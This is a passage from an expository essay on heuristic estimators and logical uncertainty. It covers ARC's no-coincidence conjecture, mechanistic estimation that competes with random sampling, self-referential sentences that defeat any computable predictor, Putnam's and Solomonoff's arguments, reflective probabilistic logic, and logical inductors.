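If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, V would accept only circuits with property P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open question about whether short, quickly checkable proofs exist for claims that no input has some easily checked property. With 99%, the advice only needs to make property P plausible. A circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, so it may also have to accept some that do not.

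Some surprising facts can be true by chance, without a reason. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, points out that ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten of them should occur by chance. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than this. Eric Neyman reports some experimental support from tests with small reversible circuits, where the structure that gave them property P was immediately visible. But small circuits have little room for complicated hidden structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

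The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, ZFC probably cannot prove or refute it, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the center might lose confidence that neural networks have the kind of explanations it seeks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of wide neural networks as another setting for the conjecture, because their outputs are nearly independent.

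### Competing with random sampling

If no known estimator has all six properties, one can object that the proposal describes what we want from a predictor without defining one. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues presented the search for such an estimator as an open problem and compared it to formalising proof, which mathematicians did only after using proofs informally for a long time. The 2024 paper still called heuristic estimators hypothetical. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a narrower goal that it could test numerically, described in *Competing with sampling*.

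The usual way to estimate the average output of a neural network is to run it on random inputs. The center's *matching sampling principle* says that, for every network design, some estimator can do at least as well by using an explanation of the network's structure. Let ε be the error we are willing to tolerate. The principle requires the following:

- The explanation is at most proportional in length to the list of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
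- The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
- It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives the estimate from the network's structure.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to match 10,000 random samples.

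In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply be the answer. To prevent this, the center gave the network a second input, c, and required good estimates of the average output for a randomly chosen c. A short explanation generally cannot contain the answers for every c.

The fourth requirement has no exact definition, but the center gives an example. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the estimator computes the output on a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for those hundred inputs, so it returns 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, unless it receives an argument about the other inputs.

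This restriction separates explanation from extrapolation, but it also prevents a mechanistic estimator from being a complete predictor. If twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, we should eventually stop expecting more, even if nobody could find a flaw in the argument for expecting them. Christiano and colleagues had already accepted this limitation in 2022, and deliberately studied only reasoning from premises to conclusions.

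The narrower goal has produced working algorithms. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several problems, including estimating permanents of random matrices and the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to simple layered neural networks with random parameters. Its method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input.

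The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests estimation algorithms on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The best algorithms use cumulant propagation, the method that could return a negative estimate for a square. They beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation.

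These networks had not been trained, and the Alignment Research Center is still working on extending the method to trained ones. Its *AlgZoo* presents a collection of much smaller networks for this purpose, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters. The random networks in the 2026 tests are hundreds of times larger, but the presumption of independence suits them better because their parameters are unrelated. Training creates relations among the parameters, and someone has to find these before an estimator can use them.

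## A predictor asked about its own predictions

A predictor that assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic must also assign probabilities to sentences about itself. If the predictor is a program, arithmetic can express claims such as "the predictor gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 0.9". The rule of iterated estimation relies on such claims, because it requires a heuristic estimator to estimate its own later estimates. Most sentences of this kind are harmless, but Gödel's technique produces, for each such predictor, some that it cannot judge well.

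### A sentence that makes every answer wrong

Let P be a computable predictor, and fix the amount of computation it may use on each question. Gödel's technique yields a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "P gives B a probability below 1/2". If P gives B a probability below 1/2, B is true and the probability is too low. If P gives B a probability of 1/2 or more, B is false and the probability is too high.

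| P's answer | B is then | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 |
| 0.3 | true | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | true | 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | false | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | false | 0.49 |
| 1 | false | 1 |

If P's answer q is below 1/2, B is true and the squared error is (1 − q)²; otherwise B is false and the error is q², so the error is at least 1/4 whatever P answers. Randomizing its answers doesn't help P. If B is instead equivalent to "P's average answer to B is below 1/2", the average squared error is still at least 1/4, because it is never smaller than the square of the average error. The threshold of 1/2 is the hardest one for P. With a threshold of 0.8, P could answer 0.79, making B true and the squared error about 0.04.

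Kosoy's hard-to-compute bit also gives every efficient program an average error of about 1/4, because none can find the answer in time. But B is hard only for P. Another program can run P on B, compare the result with 1/2, and return 1 or 0 accordingly. It takes slightly longer than P and makes no error on B. If it copies P's answers to all other sentences, it does as well as P on those and better on B.

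We can number such sentences about P to get an endless list B₁, B₂, B₃, …. Any computable predictor therefore answers badly infinitely many questions that a slower program answers perfectly. So no computable predictor is best on all questions, including the slower program, because we can write the same kind of sentence about it.

### Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine

Putnam, whose two demands on an inductive logic were examined by Mercier and colleagues, published a similar argument against Carnap's programme in 1963. Sterkenburg (2026) restates it in *Solomonoff induction* for methods that predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Ideally, such a method would be computable, and its probabilities would converge to the correct bits on every sequence that a program can generate.

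No method has both properties. Given any computable method, we can generate a sequence by running the method at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives probability 1/2 or less. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

The resulting sequence can be very simple, as it is for a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. After n bits, k of which were 1s, the rule assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. If we choose 1 whenever the two bits are equally probable, the construction produces 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The rule assigns these bits probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, … and never detects the alternation. A better method would detect it, but would fail on the more complicated sequence produced by applying the same construction to that method.

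Each question in Putnam's argument is about the next bit of some sequence. We used the predictor to construct that sequence, but the question, unlike B, does not mention the predictor. The argument therefore still applies to a predictor that does not answer questions about itself.

### A best predictor and a defined one

We can write B only if we already have an exact definition of P, so these arguments do not show that a predictor can't be precisely defined. They show only that P is not the best possible predictor.

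If we give up computability, an exact definition can yield a predictor that is best in a strong sense. Sterkenburg describes one that takes a weighted average of all computable probability distributions over sequences. On every sequence, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of each distribution by at most a constant, which is 10 bits for a distribution with weight 1/1024.

No program can compute this average, as Solomonoff noted in 1964. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which the average loses at least one bit at every step. But the distribution that gives this sequence probability 1 loses nothing, so the average's total loss should stay bounded. Leonid Levin later developed a version that also admits programs that may fail to give an answer, so they can all be listed. According to Sterkenburg, a more general form of Putnam's argument defeats this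 version too.

Even the uncomputable average may fail to converge to the truth on some sequences, because its guarantee is only relative to computable predictors, all of which may do badly. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. Mathematics certainly contains sequences that no program can generate, such as the one whose n-th bit is 1 exactly when the n-th program halts.

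Restricting the comparison also preserves a notion of "best". Kosoy does this by fixing the problem first, and the logical induction criterion does it by limiting the traders.

### The reflection principle

Even a predictor that no program computes can be asked about its own predictions if the language has a symbol for it. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, studies how accurately such a predictor can describe itself. Tarski's theorem shows that a language cannot express its own truth, but it can contain its own "subjective probability" function, according to an excerpt from the paper in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

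The construction starts with a theory T and adds a new symbol, Pr, to its language. We then want a coherent assignment Pr over the enlarged language that gives T's theorems probability 1 and that the symbol describes correctly. The obvious requirement is that, for every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b,

a < Pr(S) < b exactly when Pr("a < Pr(S) < b") = 1.

No coherent assignment satisfies this requirement. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(S) < 1". If Pr(S) is below 1, the requirement gives "Pr(S) < 1" probability 1. By equivalence, Pr(S) = 1, a contradiction. If Pr(S) = 1, then "Pr(S) < 1" also has probability 1, and the requirement read from right to left gives Pr(S) < 1, again a contradiction.

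Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only one direction, which they call the *reflection principle*:

If a < Pr(S) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(S) < b") = 1.

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the idea with a sentence that amounts to "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The formal version, W, is equivalent to "Pr(W) < 0.3".

- If Pr(W) were 0.4, the principle would give "0.35 < Pr(W) < 0.45" probability 1. This implies that W is false, so Pr(W) would be 0.
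- If Pr(W) were 0.2, the principle would give "0.15 < Pr(W) < 0.25" probability 1. This implies W, so Pr(W) would be 1.
- The only remaining possibility is Pr(W) = 0.3.

The value 0.3 causes no contradiction because the principle covers only open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. It gives probability 1 to "0.2999 < Pr(W) < 0.3001" and to the same statement for every narrower open interval around 0.3, but none of these determines whether Pr(W) is below 0.3. If the principle also covered closed intervals, we could set both endpoints to 0.3. "Pr(W) is exactly 0.3" would then have probability 1, so W would have probability 0 instead of 0.3, which is a contradiction.

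Pr gives probability 0.3 to "Pr(W) is slightly below 0.3" and 0.7 to "Pr(W) is 0.3 or slightly above". This is possible because the theory has completions that describe more than the ordinary numbers. In some of them, the value of the symbol Pr for W is less than 0.3 by a positive amount smaller than 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. These completions have a total weight of 0.3.

The principle makes Pr's statements about itself consistent, but it doesn't make Pr more accurate on W. Pr's actual probability for W is exactly 0.3, so W is false and the squared error is 0.09. With a threshold of 1/2, the error would be 1/4, the same minimum as before. With a threshold of 0.8, it would be 0.64, far worse than the error of about 0.04 for a predictor that answered 0.79.

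### Why a reflective assignment exists

The sentence W illustrates the idea behind the existence proof. Suppose we tell a reasoner that Pr(W) is q, to arbitrary but not perfect precision, and ask what probability she should give W. If q is below 0.3, she must answer 1. If q is above 0.3, she must answer 0. If q is exactly 0.3, she can give any answer from 0 to 1. The graph of her permitted answers against q is a horizontal line at height 1, then a vertical segment at 0.3, then a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where her answer equals q, crosses the vertical segment at height 0.3. If she had to give a single answer at every q, the graph would jump across the diagonal without meeting it.

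The full proof treats all sentences at once, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* outlines:

1. Consider the set of all coherent assignments over the enlarged language that give T's theorems probability 1. Averages and limits of such assignments also belong to this set.
2. For each assignment P in the set, collect every sentence "a < Pr(S) < b" that is true when the symbol stands for P. Let f(P) be the set of assignments that give all the collected sentences probability 1.
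3. f(P) is never empty, because T's axioms do not mention the new symbol and so allow it to stand for P. Averages of assignments in f(P) also belong to f(P).
4. Suppose P₁, P₂, … approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, where each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). Then Q belongs to f(P). If P(S) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(S) for large n. Each of these Qₙ therefore gives "a < Pr(S) < b" probability 1, and so does Q.
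5. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to functions whose values are sets, now implies that some P belongs to f(P). This P satisfies the reflection principle.

The fourth step would fail with closed intervals. For example, the values 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on are all greater than 0.3, but their limit is 0.3, which satisfies "at most 0.3".

The proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no algorithm for finding it, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, presents one that a program can approach through successive guesses. No program can compute a coherent assignment over PA to a requested precision, so little improvement on this is possible.

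The principle also doesn't determine a unique assignment. Let V be equivalent to "Pr(V) > 1/2". Setting Pr(V) to 1 satisfies the principle, because "Pr(V) > 1/2" then has probability 1. But 0 and 1/2 are equally acceptable values for Pr(V).

A reflective assignment also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle, because a contradiction would follow. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the assignment must give probability 0 to its being both coherent and reflective in this sense, so it cannot start with a small positive probability and raise it by conditioning.

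### Prices that approach the threshold

We can define the same kind of sentence for a logical inductor on each day n. Let Bₙ be equivalent to "the price of Bₙ on day n is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Bₙ on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows, and that the same holds for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

To see why, suppose the price were below 0.75 on infinitely many days. Bₙ is true on each of those days. A trader could buy one share when the price is 0.75 or less, buy smoothly less as the price rises, and buy nothing at 0.78, while keeping its unsettled purchases within a fixed limit. Every share it bought would gain at least 22 cents once the deductive process had computed the price on the day of purchase. If the price were instead above 0.85 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling shares in sentences that are false. Either trader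 would exploit the market, and the same argument works for any other thresholds below and above 0.8.

This result depends on requiring traders to respond continuously to prices. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.80 would profit from Bₙ at every price, because Bₙ is true exactly when the trader buys. It would exploit every market, so no logical inductor could exist if the criterion allowed such traders. With continuous traders, a balancing price always exists.

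The price comes so close to 0.8 that efficient traders cannot tell whether it will be above or below. The share of true sentences among the first n also returns close to 80% infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend who can read your beliefs with a brain scanner and asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you became confident that the claim was true, it would become false, and vice versa.

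After day n, Bₙ is easy to settle by calculating that day's price precisely enough. The market's later prices for Bₙ therefore approach 1 if Bₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The slower program that answers perfectly can be the same logical inductor, run for more days.

### What an inductor learns about its own prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a general theorem about how an inductor prices statements about its own current prices. Suppose S₁, S₂, … is a quickly computable sequence of sentences, and the price of Sₙ on day n is always 0.75. Then the price on day n of "today's price of Sₙ is between 0.7 and 0.8" tends to 1, and the price of "today's price of Sₙ is between 0.8 and 0.9" tends to 0.

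The theorem guarantees nothing within a margin around the endpoints. The margin can shrink on any schedule that an efficient program can compute, such as 1/n. With a margin of 1/n, a price of 0.70001 on day 1,000,000 would be far enough above 0.7 for the theorem to apply. The prices of the paradoxical sentences Bₙ eventually stay inside every such margin around 0.8. If the price of Bₙ were clearly below 0.8, the market would price "today's price of Bₙ is below 0.8" near 1. But this sentence is equivalent to Bₙ, so the price of Bₙ would also have to be near 1, contradicting the assumption that it was below 0.8.

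An inductor's current prices also come to match its expected later prices. Suppose today's prices imply that a sentence's price on some later day will be either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. The expected later price is then 0.6, so today's price must also be close to 0.6. This property holds approximately, and only in the limit along quickly computable sequences. It is the counterpart of the iterated estimation rule for heuristic estimators.

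A stronger theorem concerns what Garrabrant and colleagues call *self-trust*. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for a sentence, given that the sentence's later price will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if the sentence seems unlikely now. The inductor treats a high future price as evidence that the sentence is true.

Unlimited trust of this kind would be a mistake. Let Cₙ be equivalent to "the price of Cₙ on a certain later day is below 0.5". If that price is exactly 0.5, Cₙ is false, so today's probability for Cₙ given that price should be 0 instead of 0.5. The theorem avoids this problem by using a gradual condition, which counts fully when the later price is clearly above the threshold and less as the price approaches it. Assuming only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, on either side, the inductor gives Cₙ a probability of about 0.5.

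Neither approach, then, gives a predictor exact knowledge of its own probabilities. A reflective assignment gives probability 1 to arbitrarily precise statements about its values, but can't always do so for statements of the exact values, and no program computes it. An inductor is computable, but its estimates of its own prices are only approximate and may be badly wrong for any finite number of days. A co-author of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) told a reader that he would prefer to have exact statements but considered their loss modest. He compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between rounded decimal numbers.
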